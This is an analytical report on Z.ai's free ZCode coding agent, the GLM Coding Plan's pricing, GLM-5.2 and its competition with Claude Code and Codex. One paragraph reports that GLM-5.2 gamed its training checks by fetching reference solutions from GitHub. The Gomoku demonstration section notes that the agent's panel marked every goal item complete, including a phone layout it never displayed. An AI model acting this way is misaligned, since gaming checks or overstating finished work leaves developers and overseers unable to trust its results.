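# ZCode: Z.ai's free coding agent and its competition with Claude Code and Codex

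## Coding agents, harnesses and why a model company would give one away

ZCode is a desktop coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results over many steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot returns one answer. ZCode is made by Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu and listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Since 1 July 2026, Z.ai has promoted it worldwide as the official tool for its GLM-5.2 model. ZCode is free to download, and Z.ai earns its money from use of the underlying model, mainly through a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, which developers can also use in other companies' tools.

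A coding agent's model, the program around it and the payment plan are separate, though they look like a single product to the user. A developer can get them from different companies, and each company chooses which of them to charge for.

### One bug, start to finish

The model produces text. It can write a likely fix for a bug from a description, but it cannot open a file or run a test on its own. For that it needs a harness, the program that gives the model tools, manages the text it receives and decides what runs next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for this layer, though usage elsewhere is a little looser. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" for the loop that repeatedly calls the model and "harness" for the software scaffold around that loop. Shen's (2026) South China Morning Post report on the launch, *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent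 amid Anthropic rivalry*, described ZCode as a harness for GLM-5.2.

Suppose an online shop's software applies a 10 per cent discount twice, so that a $100 order comes to $81 instead of $90, and an automated test fails. The developer types an instruction to fix the test. The harness adds it to the end of a longer prompt that also contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the permission rules and the name of the project folder. It sends the whole prompt to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. The model's reply is a request to run the tests. The harness runs them on the developer's computer, adds the error message to the conversation and sends everything back. The model's next replies request a search for the code that applies the discount, and then the contents of two files. After receiving these, the model writes a replacement line, and the harness saves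 it to the file, perhaps after asking the developer's permission.

The tests run again, and a different one fails because the new line also removed the discount from the printed invoice. The harness adds that error to the conversation too. The model writes another edit, and the tests pass. The model then returns a plain message with no tool request, so the harness stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's agent, where a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

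The model diagnosed the problem and wrote both edits. The harness ran the tests and sent the new error back to the model. Otherwise, the faulty first fix would have stayed in place. The subscription paid for the model's eight replies.

Developers can and do mix harnesses and models from different companies. Codex sends its requests to an address that the user can change, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) concluded that its command-line program can work with any model behind a compatible interface. Other harnesses offer "bring your own key", a setting that connects the tool to another company's model through the user's own account there. ZCode has this setting, according to Techzine's *Z.ai takes on Cursor and Claude Code with free ZCode*, so a developer can use it without buying anything from Z.ai. Developers can also use GLM-5.2 without ZCode, because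 the model has open weights, meaning that Z.ai has published its parameters for others to run, and outside providers sell access to it.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

Companies measure and charge for model use in tokens, each a word or part of one. Each of the eight calls in the discount example carried the whole conversation up to that point, including the instructions, files and any error messages. If the opening prompt takes 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the last call sends 24,000 tokens and all eight together send 136,000. A job of forty calls sends 1.96 million tokens, more than fourteen times as many for five times the calls. In general, *n* calls send *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, where *P* is the opening prompt and *d* is what each step adds, so on long jobs the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

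Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, which can omit details from early on.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by running eight models in the OpenHands harness, four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mostly because of the text going into the model. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs differed thirtyfold. Beyond a moderate level, using more tokens did not produce more correct answers. *Tokenomics* (2026), which examined multi-agent systems, found that code review used more tokens than any other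 stage, including writing the initial code.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use. On the same tasks, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three, but such differences matter for any company that competes on price, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive per bug fixed.

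Providers reduce the cost by caching. When a prompt begins with text that their servers have just processed, providers reuse that work and charge much less for it. *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that this lowers the price but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed, re-reading cached text was still the largest cost. Caching also depends on the harness, because the start of the prompt must stay identical. Bolin recounts how an early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order and lost the benefit of caching. A company that sells model use at a flat price therefore has a reason besides marketing to want customers to use its own harness, since a careful harness makes each customer cheaper to serve.

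Under pay-per-token pricing, the customer pays for what the model processes, usually at separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output. The seller recovers the cost of heavy use, but the customer cannot know the price of a repair until it is finished. Under a subscription, the customer pays a flat fee and the seller bears the cost of heavy use. Sellers limit that cost with a usage allowance, which caps model use over a period such as five hours or a week. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suited chatbots because typical users consumed a bounded, predictable amount, and that this assumption fails for agents. Because the allowance limits how much work the fee buys, a company can raise the price of that work by shrinking the allowance and leaving the fee unchanged.

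### Z.ai and its rivals

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and launched ZCode within weeks. By then, according to Shen, harnesses had become a major area of competition between Chinese and American AI companies. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent, which runs in the terminal (the text window where developers type commands), in a desktop app and inside code editors. Codex is OpenAI's family of agents, which includes a command-line program, a cloud service and an extension for the editor VS Code. Cursor is a code editor built around AI, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion shortly before ZCode launched. GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary GitHub, had the most users, about 20 million according to Techzine, of whom 4.7 million paid. Antigravity is Google's coding agent.

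### Why give the harness away?

One explanation treats the harness as a complement of the model. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his site Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky applied the textbook rule about complements to software companies. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complements falls, so a company should want whatever people buy alongside its product to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky's examples include Netscape, which gave away its web browser in the 1990s to sell server software. The server software did poorly, and AOL/Time Warner dropped it after buying the company.

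Netscape's case shows that giving away a popular product does not guarantee sales of the paid one. According to Gwern's *Laws of Tech*, the strategy works only if the company dominates one layer of the product while competition pushes prices down in the others. Z.ai does not obviously meet that condition, because other providers can sell GLM-5.2 and ZCode users with a key from elsewhere can send their work to a different model.

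*Two-Sided Network Effects*, however, sets out a formal model in which a free product can be profitable without tying or lock-in. A firm can rationally keep a product free for good if the extra demand for its other product more than covers the cost. If each free user costs $5 in support and trial tokens and each subscriber brings $50 in profit, one free user in ten has to subscribe just to cover those costs, before the company recovers any of what it spent building the program. On this account, ZCode's free users should become paying users of Z.ai's models, and the program can stay free even if the price of the model rises. A large number of downloads would not be enough to confirm this, since many users may never pay. Even at Copilot, an established product, fewer than a quarter of users did.

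Z.ai is also a newcomer to this market, and newcomers often set a low price to win a wide share of customers quickly, which is called penetration pricing. The price need not go up afterwards, because a firm may be counting on its costs falling as it grows. Spann, Fischer and Tellis (2015), in *Skimming or Penetration?*, followed 663 digital cameras in one European country over four years and found penetration pricing in a fifth of them. Those cameras launched about 18 per cent below the market price for comparable features and then fell further below it. Penetration pricing should bring fast growth in users while the low price lasts, so the discount has failed in its purpose if growth stalls.

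But a camera buyer pays once, while a subscriber pays every month, and repeat purchases bring in switching costs. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines these as arising whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with another. A familiar example is buying a printer that takes only its maker's ink.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give the simplest model of switching costs. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either firm *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing firms costs the customer *s*. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under *c*₂ + *s*, because its rival cannot profitably charge less than *c*₂. Both firms foresee that profit and compete for it in the first period, which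 pushes the opening price down to *c*₁ − *s*. With costs of $20 a month and a switching cost of $15, the customer pays $5 and then $35, for a total of $40, the same as if switching were free.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low opening prices can attract people who never buy anything afterwards, which is a risk for any company that gives away trial tokens. Klemperer thinks switching costs usually raise overall prices and profits, though he concedes that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. But when switching costs are small, competition for new customers can lower average prices.

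If Z.ai is relying on switching costs, it should raise prices once users have settled in, either openly or by reducing usage allowances. (Farrell and Klemperer observe that sellers can exploit captive customers with low quality as well as high prices.) Users should also stay when a rival becomes cheaper, as long as the saving is less than the trouble of switching. Whether users stay is the better test, because prices can rise for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or, by Spolsky's reasoning, stronger demand for the model.

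Switching costs also affect which customers a newcomer can win. An established company that charges old and new customers the same price tends to keep it high to profit from the old ones, which leaves room for a cheaper entrant to pick up new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. Winning a rival's existing customers is much harder, so ZCode should do better among developers who have not yet chosen an agent than among those already settled in Claude Code.

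It is unclear how large these switching costs are for coding agents. A developer who has worked in one harness for months has learned its commands, written instruction files for it and built up saved sessions. Switching would therefore have a cost even if the new harness were free, as Spolsky noted of Microsoft Office. But some of that work carries over. Claude Code, for example, can read an instruction file written for other agents in place of its own. Changing the model inside a harness may require only a new API key.

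Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, do not settle the matter. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, handled about 80 per cent of tokens there between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90 per cent as well. The paper attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid switching costs. But changing models on OpenRouter is easy, so a preference for the better model explains the premium at least as well. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found that overall demand responded only weakly to price. Hobbyists were far more sensitive to price, but a low price alone was not enough to win users.

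*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. If developers treat harnesses the same way, many could install ZCode for free and keep paying for the agent they already have, so ZCode could gain many users without its rivals losing subscribers.

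## 2025 to June 2026: the GLM Coding Plan and GLM-5.2

Before promoting its own harness, Z.ai sold its models for use in other companies' harnesses. It launched the GLM Coding Plan in 2025, when GLM-4.5 was its leading model. Subscribers paid a flat fee for a key that worked in Claude Code, Cline (a coding agent that runs inside the editor VS Code) and many other tools, with one usage allowance shared across them. remio's *The GLM Coding Plan Went Viral in North America*, a post on a software vendor's blog, puts the number of compatible tools at over 20. The post may not be reliable, since it also wrongly reports that Z.ai issued no press release.

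### A subscription that ran in rivals' tools

The GLM Coding Plan's opening price was very low. In *zAI and Cline deliver frontier-level AI coding for just $3*, a post for Cline, Baumann described a Lite tier at $3 a month, with 120 prompts every five hours, and a Pro tier at $15, with 600. Baumann compared these with Anthropic's Claude Max subscription at $200 a month. Z.ai's press release, *Z.ai Launches GLM Coding Plan, Making Top-Tier AI Development Accessible to All*, described a Max tier with four times Pro's usage at twice its price, and claimed that this was three times the usage allowed by the comparable Claude Max plan.

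These allowances counted prompts, meaning instructions from the developer. A single prompt could start a job like the forty-call one in the previous section, which sends 1.96 million tokens. A Lite subscriber who ran one such job a day would use a tiny part of the allowance but send about 59 million tokens a month for $3, and Z.ai would bear the cost of processing them.

Running GLM inside Claude Code took little more than a change of settings. Claude Code normally sends requests to Anthropic's servers in Anthropic's format. The personal blog post *Z.ai API Developer Guide 2026* (2026) explains that Z.ai set up an address on its own servers that accepts the same format. Once the developer enters this address and a Z.ai key, Claude Code works as before, but the replies come from GLM and Z.ai collects the subscription fee. Anthropic had paid to develop Claude Code but earned nothing from this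 model use.

Bitdoze's *Z Code Review*, a hands-on account from early 2026, lists equivalent addresses at two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so the guide is wrong to call Z.ai the only company besides Anthropic with one. A developer who had moved from Claude to GLM in a few minutes could move on to Moonshot's Kimi or DeepSeek the same way, so the plan itself did little to keep developers from switching.

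Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled by companies from excluded regions, including any that are majority-owned, wherever they operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, training one model on another's output. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) linked the change to chief executive Dario Amodei's public support for technological sanctions on China.

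The new rule did not stop American or European developers from running GLM in Claude Code. They were not Chinese-controlled customers, and Anthropic's announcement concerned access to its own services and did not mention other companies' models. Chinese-owned businesses abroad lost permission to use Claude, which probably made GLM more attractive to them. But the rule also showed how exposed Z.ai was. The press release for the Coding Plan gives Z.ai's country as Singapore, and a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is the kind of customer Anthropic had decided to refuse. Z.ai was selling a subscription that many people would use in Claude Code, which Anthropic could change at any time.

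### From $3 to $18

Demand soon exceeded what Z.ai could serve. According to remio, Z.ai at one point limited new sign-ups to 20 per cent of normal capacity because requests to GLM-4.7, then its current model, were overwhelming its computers.

Then Z.ai raised the price twice. Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, reported for Reuters on 12 February that new subscribers would pay at least 30 per cent more, effective immediately, but existing subscribers would not. Z.ai also abolished the first-purchase discount behind the $3 price, so Lite now cost newcomers abroad about $10 a month, more than three times as much.

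Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* reports over 242,000 paying developers and presents the price rise as evidence that customers had come to value quality over low prices. It also describes a shortage of computing power that had lasted since February. A company with more customers than it can serve has reason to raise prices whatever they think of its quality, so the increase alone is weak evidence that customers' priorities had changed.

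The second increase came on 11 April and, by remio's account, applied only outside China. Lite went to $18 a month, Pro to $72 and Max to $160, while Chinese customers continued to pay about $7, $21 and $68. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the plans in June at $12.60 to $112 a month. These prices are exactly 30 per cent below $18 and $160, probably because of a discount for a longer commitment, so they offer some support for the foreign prices. Developers in China called the difference a "passport tax". Some foreigners with access to Chinese payment systems avoided it by buying the domestic plan, which had no technical restriction on use abroad.

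At $18, Lite cost only $2 less than Anthropic's Claude Pro subscription, though the two plans have different allowances. Z.ai had started with penetration pricing but gave up most of the discount within months. By contrast, the cameras that Spann and colleagues followed launched at low prices, which then fell further.

The switching-cost model in the previous section predicts low prices for new customers and higher prices for existing ones. In February Z.ai did the reverse, raising prices for new subscribers but not for existing ones. A shortage of computing power explains this better than a plan to exploit captive users, since higher prices for newcomers slow the growth of demand. Complaints about allowances fit the switching-cost model somewhat better. Some subscribers reported that they could do less per session after Z.ai moved the plan to its next model, GLM-5.1, which for them amounted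 to a price rise. remio gives no measurements, so the size of any cut is unknown.

Sales continued to grow through both increases. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports revenue of RMB825 million from its open platform and API, the category that includes the plan, up from RMB29 million a year earlier. The category's share of total revenue rose from 15 to 87 per cent. Z.ai's main source of revenue had shifted within a year from installing models on customers' own computers to serving developers and businesses over the internet. The category also includes pay-per-token sales, whose average price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, so the figures do not show how much the plan contributed.

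### ZCode before and after version 3.0

By the time of these price rises, Z.ai also had a harness. A user on the product-launch site Product Hunt dates the first version of ZCode to late 2025. These early versions hosted agents from other companies, and Bitdoze's review shows that ZCode followed Claude Code especially closely. It read project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, kept its "skills" (reusable instructions for particular tasks) in Claude Code's folders, and installed extensions from Claude Code's official plugin marketplace, so developers who already used Claude Code could reuse much of their setup.

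Z.ai added a graphical interface that placed a file manager, a terminal, a Git panel and a browser preview around the conversation with the agent. Each message created a checkpoint, so users could restore the code as it stood at any earlier point in the conversation. The reviewer, who had used ZCode for a week, liked this feature best. Users could also scan a code with a phone to follow a long job. The app ran on macOS and Windows and was free.

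ZCode also let users connect models from Anthropic, OpenRouter, Moonshot or DeepSeek, or one on their own machine. Only a few extras encouraged them to use Z.ai, such as the add-ons for image analysis and web search, which required a Z.ai key. The early ZCode was therefore a loose complement to GLM, since someone could use it every day with Claude's models and plugins and pay Z.ai nothing.

Version 3.0, released on 13 June 2026, tied ZCode more closely to GLM. According to DoNews' *智谱发布ZCode 3.0* (2026), a short Chinese news item, Z.ai switched the app entirely to its own ZCode Agent and adapted it to GLM-5.2, which became available to all Coding Plan subscribers the same day. Z.ai would focus on this agent in later versions and stop maintaining the connections to other companies' agents. The release also added a workspace that groups tasks, a project knowledge base called Zread and a diagram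 of a project's Git branches. The DoNews item carries a notice that an AI model generated it, which would normally make it a less reliable source, but the user on Product Hunt also describes version 3.0 as built around an in-house agent.

Z.ai removed third-party agents from ZCode but continued to support third-party models. A developer with an Anthropic key could still use Claude in ZCode, though Z.ai's own agent would now control the session.

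Z.ai had several reasons to want that control. Its own agent could make better use of caching. Z.ai's interim results list caching among ZCode's jobs, along with context management, task scheduling and checking results. An in-house agent also removed the dependence on Claude Code, whose owner had excluded Chinese-controlled customers nine months earlier. Management had also told shareholders that the commercial value of its technology equals a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers consume. On that view, a program that keeps a model working for hours is worth giving away because it uses more tokens. Z.ai has not published its reasons for the switch, so the weight of each can only be inferred.

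### What GLM-5.2 is

Z.ai released the model in stages, starting with Coding Plan subscribers on 13 June. Product Hunt's launch page, *GLM-5.2*, listed the open weights, the pay-per-token API and the public chatbot as coming the following week. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 16 June, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026), and Z.ai published its technical blog post, *GLM-5.2* (2026), the next day. For three days, subscribers had exclusive access to the model, which Z.ai could give them at no cost to itself.

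GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, according to Z.ai's page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. (Some other pages, including DeepLearning.AI's, list the total as 753 billion.) It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialized blocks and so needs far less computation per token than its size suggests. All 744 billion parameters must still fit in memory, which takes about 1.5 terabytes at the standard precision of two bytes each, or half that in the compressed version Z.ai also offers. Few individual developers own such hardware, so the open weights matter most to companies that run the model and sell access to it in competition with Z.ai.

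GLM-5.2's context window holds one million tokens, up from 200,000 in GLM-5. In a long context, selecting which earlier tokens to use for each new one takes a lot of computation. A component called an indexer makes that selection. Z.ai ran the indexer once for every four layers of the network and reused the result in the other three, which it says reduces the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the window is full. Z.ai also sped up text generation. A smaller model proposes the next few tokens, and GLM-5.2 checks them and keeps an average of 5.47 at a time, compared with 4.56 for GLM-5.1. Both changes lower the cost of serving the long, repetitive conversations that coding agents produce.

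Users can choose between two reasoning levels, "max" (the default) and the cheaper "high", or turn reasoning off. Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the model.

DeepLearning.AI also reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on long tasks and rewarded it for passing automatic checks. The model found ways to pass without doing the work, such as fetching a reference solution from GitHub, and did so more often than GLM-5.1 had. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool requests and a second language model to judge them. When the second model confirmed a shortcut, the system returned dummy data and training continued.

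### Did Z.ai train it only on Huawei chips?

Techzine reported at ZCode's launch that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, without any American hardware. remio claimed, without citing a source, that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.1 on about 100,000 Ascend chips using Huawei's MindSpore software. If these reports are true, American export controls on Nvidia's chips failed to stop a Chinese company from training a model close to the best.

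Z.ai's own documents do not support the claim. The company's page for the model family describes GLM-5's architecture, training software and amount of training data, but not its training hardware. In the annual results, management discussed Chinese chips at some length, but for inference, which means running a finished model for customers. It said GLM models run about as efficiently on domestic chips as on leading foreign ones. The interim results describe domestic chips as "a primary inference compute resource" and mention an inference cluster of over 100,000 of them.

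That last number matches remio's figure for training, but remio's post predates the interim results, so its figure cannot be a misreading of them. Z.ai also told shareholders that GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, was the first model for which it had fully deployed a domestic cluster to serve very large traffic. Training and serving can use different machines, so this does not refute the claim about GLM-5.2. Still, a listed company that had trained its flagship model without foreign chips would have good reason to tell its shareholders, and the management discussions in these two announcements contain no such statement. The safest description is that Z.ai relies heavily on Chinese chips to run its models and has not shown that it trained GLM-5.2 on them alone.

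### What the tests measured

Most of the scores in the launch coverage came from Z.ai. SWE-bench Pro gives a model problems from real software repositories and tests the code it writes. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete by typing commands and checks the result. DeepSWE also tests software engineering, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, reports a score of 46.2 on it. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* labels Z.ai's published scores as vendor-reported. The table compares them with other testers' results.

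| Test | GLM-5.2 | Comparison | Who ran or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | GLM-5.1: 58.4 | Z.ai |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | Claude Opus 4.8: 85.0 | Z.ai |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | – | Z.ai |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | 51 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56; GPT-5.5: 55 | Artificial Analysis |
| Code Arena WebDev | 1,593 | Claude Fable 5: 1,654 | Arena.ai, from users' votes |
| Snowflake, single attempt | 47.6% | Claude Opus 4.7: 53.7% | Snowflake |
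| Snowflake, best of three | 66% | Claude Opus 4.7: 67% | Snowflake |

The Terminal-Bench score depends partly on the harness. Z.ai scored 81.0 with Terminus-2 and 82.7, 1.7 points higher, with Anthropic's Claude Code. The second score appears in a Hugging Face record, *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results*, where Z.ai labeled it as its best. Days after Z.ai dropped other companies' agents from ZCode, its best published result on this test was still the one from Claude Code.

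Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 mainly for long jobs, but its benchmark results on such jobs varied too widely to reliably predict how it would do on others. On FrontierSWE it came within 1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8. On PostTrainBench, which measures how well an agent can improve four small language models by further training, it scored 34.3 per cent to Opus 4.8's 34.1. But on SWE-Marathon it reached only half of Opus 4.8's score, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*.

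Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gives better evidence of overall standing because it runs the same tests on every model. GLM-5.2 first scored 51 on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine evaluations. That placed it first among open-weight models, seven points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3, and five points behind Anthropic's best listed model. In a later version of the index, GLM-5.2 scored 39 and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2's score fell because the index was harder, but its gap to Anthropic's best listed model also grew to twelve points.

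### How much cheaper?

GLM-5.2 costs as little as a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for similar ability, according to DeepLearning.AI, which used Artificial Analysis' figures. The Decoder's *Snowflake CEO finds GLM-5.2 competitive with Opus 4.7* gives GLM-5.2's list prices as $1.40 per million fresh input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.7.

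Coding agents, however, mostly re-read cached text, for which the price difference is much smaller: $0.26 per million tokens for GLM-5.2 and $0.50 for Opus 4.7. In the forty-call job from the previous section, only 88,000 of the 1.96 million input tokens are new. With perfect caching, the input would cost about $0.61 with GLM-5.2 and $1.38 with Opus 4.7, or 2.3 times as much. By comparison, Opus 4.7 costs 3.6 times as much per token for new input and 5.7 times as much for output.

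The calculation also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. Morph's *GLM-5.2*, from a company that sells coding tools, puts the real cost at about $0.46 per task, closer to the leading models than the token price suggests. Z.ai told its shareholders that the GLM series costs around $0.20 per task, based on Artificial Analysis data from late August. The two figures may be based on different tasks or settings. Cost per task is still the better measure. The most detailed public comparison of it came from a possible customer.

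### Snowflake's 103 tasks

Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyzes data for businesses, tested GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.7 on 103 tasks similar to its own work. Each task required code that would run on both Snowflake's system and DuckDB, a free database program. Each model attempted every task three times. Sridhar Ramaswamy, Snowflake's chief executive, published the results. Snowflake had no model of its own to promote in the comparison, but it planned to offer GLM-5.2 to its customers.

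GLM-5.2 solved 66 per cent of the 103 tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Opus 4.7 solved 67 per cent, a difference of one task. The success rate for a single attempt was 47.6 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 53.7 per cent for Opus 4.7.

The best-of-three score counts a task as solved whether the model succeeds once or all three times. The published percentages match 147 successes for GLM-5.2 and 166 for Opus 4.7 in 309 attempts (103 tasks, three attempts each). GLM-5.2 solved 68 tasks at least once, and about 72 per cent of its attempts at those tasks succeeded. Opus 4.7 solved almost the same number at least once but was more dependable, succeeding in about 80 per cent of its attempts at them.

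This matters more when nothing checks the result. If a project has good automated tests, the harness can detect a failed attempt and start again, so the best-of-three score is a fair guide to what the developer gets, though retries take extra time and tokens. Without such tests, the developer sees one answer and has to notice if it is wrong. In 100 such jobs, GLM-5.2 would have left about 52 unsolved at the first attempt and Opus 4.7 about 46. The test had only 103 tasks, so that gap could shrink or grow considerably if the test were repeated.

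In another evaluation, GLM-5.2's ranking also depended on the number of attempts. The personal blog post *How Good Are GLM5.2, Claude Fable 5, and Others* reports that the model solved 45.6 per cent of tasks in one attempt, which ranked fifth, and 59.2 per cent in five, which ranked third.

GLM-5.2 was also less efficient. Over the whole Snowflake test, it used 860 million tokens, or about 2.8 million per attempt, while Opus 4.7 used 439 million, or about 1.4 million per attempt. On one task, GLM-5.2 made 411 tool calls in 24 minutes, checking row counts, missing values and column types, and failed all three attempts. Opus 4.7 solved that task with 49 calls in nine minutes. Ramaswamy criticized GLM-5.2 for giving up too early on some tasks and obsessively checking the wrong things on others. But its habit of testing code on both databases helped on other tasks, and there were a few that only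 GLM-5.2 solved.

The extra tokens could cancel much of the price advantage. The test would have cost about $1,200 with GLM-5.2 and $2,200 with Opus 4.7 if all the tokens had been fresh input, and about $220 with either model if all had been cached input. A real bill would include both kinds of input plus output, which is much cheaper with GLM-5.2. So GLM-5.2 was probably cheaper for Snowflake, but by less than the phrase "fraction of the cost" in The Decoder's headline implies. Opus 4.7 was also no longer Anthropic's best model, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were already out.

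### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, its most advanced publicly available model. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) attributes this to a directive from Washington that blocked foreign users. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5. According to DoNews, the US government cited national security and suspected that users could get around the models' safeguards. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not always verify where its users came from.

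A release of this size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the restriction cannot have prompted the model or the new version of ZCode. At most it could have influenced the release date, and there is no evidence that it did. It may have influenced how Z.ai presented the model a few days later. In the model card released with the weights, Z.ai promised "no regional limits" and "technical access without borders". Both phrases describe the MIT license accurately and would have appealed to a developer in Berlin or Bangalore who had just lost access to Fable 5.

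The restriction probably helped GLM-5.2 get attention, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's own merits. Claude Opus 4.8, which outscored GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index, was not restricted, so foreign developers could keep working without a Chinese model. The praise Shen collected was mostly about quality and cost. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, had used GLM-5.2 "all day" and called it the first open model good enough for daily work. This is one experienced user's impression after a short trial, but it has nothing to do with nationality or access.

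The episode gave companies outside the United States a reason to consider open weights, apart from benchmark performance. Anthropic's September 2025 rule had excluded customers because of who owned them. The June 2026 directive cut off everyone else abroad overnight. A company that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep running it whatever Washington, Beijing or Z.ai later decided. Coding Plan subscribers did not have that protection, because the plan runs on Z.ai's servers and Z.ai can change its terms.

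The interruption lasted less than three weeks. Techzine reported in early July that the US government had lifted the restriction, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July. At the same time, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, drawn up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It later published details of the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Z.ai began promoting ZCode worldwide the day Fable 5 returned.

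## July 2026: what ZCode is and how it works

When Z.ai began promoting ZCode on 1 July 2026, it was a desktop app for macOS and Windows, with a beta version for Linux. Z.ai calls it an "agentic development environment". Copes, who tried it on a real website, notes in *A deep dive into ZCode* that it has no traditional code editor. The developer describes a result in a prompt box at the centre of the window, the agent writes the code, and the developer reviews the changes.

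Each job in ZCode is a "task" that keeps the conversation, changed files, terminal output, a built-in browser and the project's Git changes together. A user on Product Hunt's *ZCode* page argued that this stops the agent from losing track of its work halfway through a long build. The harness can send the model web page contents or a list of Git changes, as well as test errors like those in the discount example, so the developer doesn't have to copy them between windows. The app also includes a command-line version that runs without the window, according to Amplifying's *ZCode*, an entry in an index of coding agents.

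### A board game in three minutes

Z.ai's launch page, *Simple, Fast, Vibe‑Ready*, shows one task from start to finish. The prompt is for a game of Gomoku against the computer, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. The agent tries to list the project folder and check its Git state, but both commands fail, and it concludes that there is no existing game to extend. It then writes 733 lines across three files: a web page, a style sheet and a 471-line JavaScript file containing the rules and the opponent. The opponent scores points near the stones already on the board for attack and defence, then plays the best one.

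The agent then runs a syntax check on the JavaScript, which passes. It notices that the page loads a font from the internet, removes the font so that the game works offline, and finishes after 3 minutes and 1 second. In its closing message, the agent reports the check and says that it "did not run an interactive browser session", so the user still has to test the game by playing it.

The warning is useful because a syntax check reads a program without running it, so a game that declared a win after four stones or let the computer move twice would pass. The agent also edited two more files after the check and tested neither. ZCode has a browser, so the agent could have tested the game properly, although GLM-5.2 could not read screenshots without an add-on. A panel beside the conversation still marks the goal as complete, with all five items done, including a phone layout that the agent had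 never displayed.

The demonstration may not be a single recording. The app is set to GLM-5.2, but one line of the output is dated 19 April 2026, eight weeks before Z.ai released that model. The Git panel also shows a named branch, though Git had just reported that the folder was not a repository. Z.ai may have used an early build of the model or assembled the page from several runs. The demonstration shows how the app works, but it is weak evidence of how well GLM-5.2 performs in it.

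### How a Goal works

Normally the model decides when a job is done, and in the demonstration it stopped without playing the game. ZCode's Goal feature changes that rule. Yicai's *智谱宣布ZCode全面升级，四大新功能上线* (2026), a Chinese news item, outlines the cycle, and Dragos (2026), in *ZCode AI Review 2026*, a hands-on review with referral links, adds the details. Applied to the shop with the faulty discount, it would work like this:

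1. The developer types "/goal" and a result that the agent can check, such as "all tests pass and the invoice still shows the discount".
2. ZCode divides the goal into smaller jobs: find the discount code, correct it, check the invoice.
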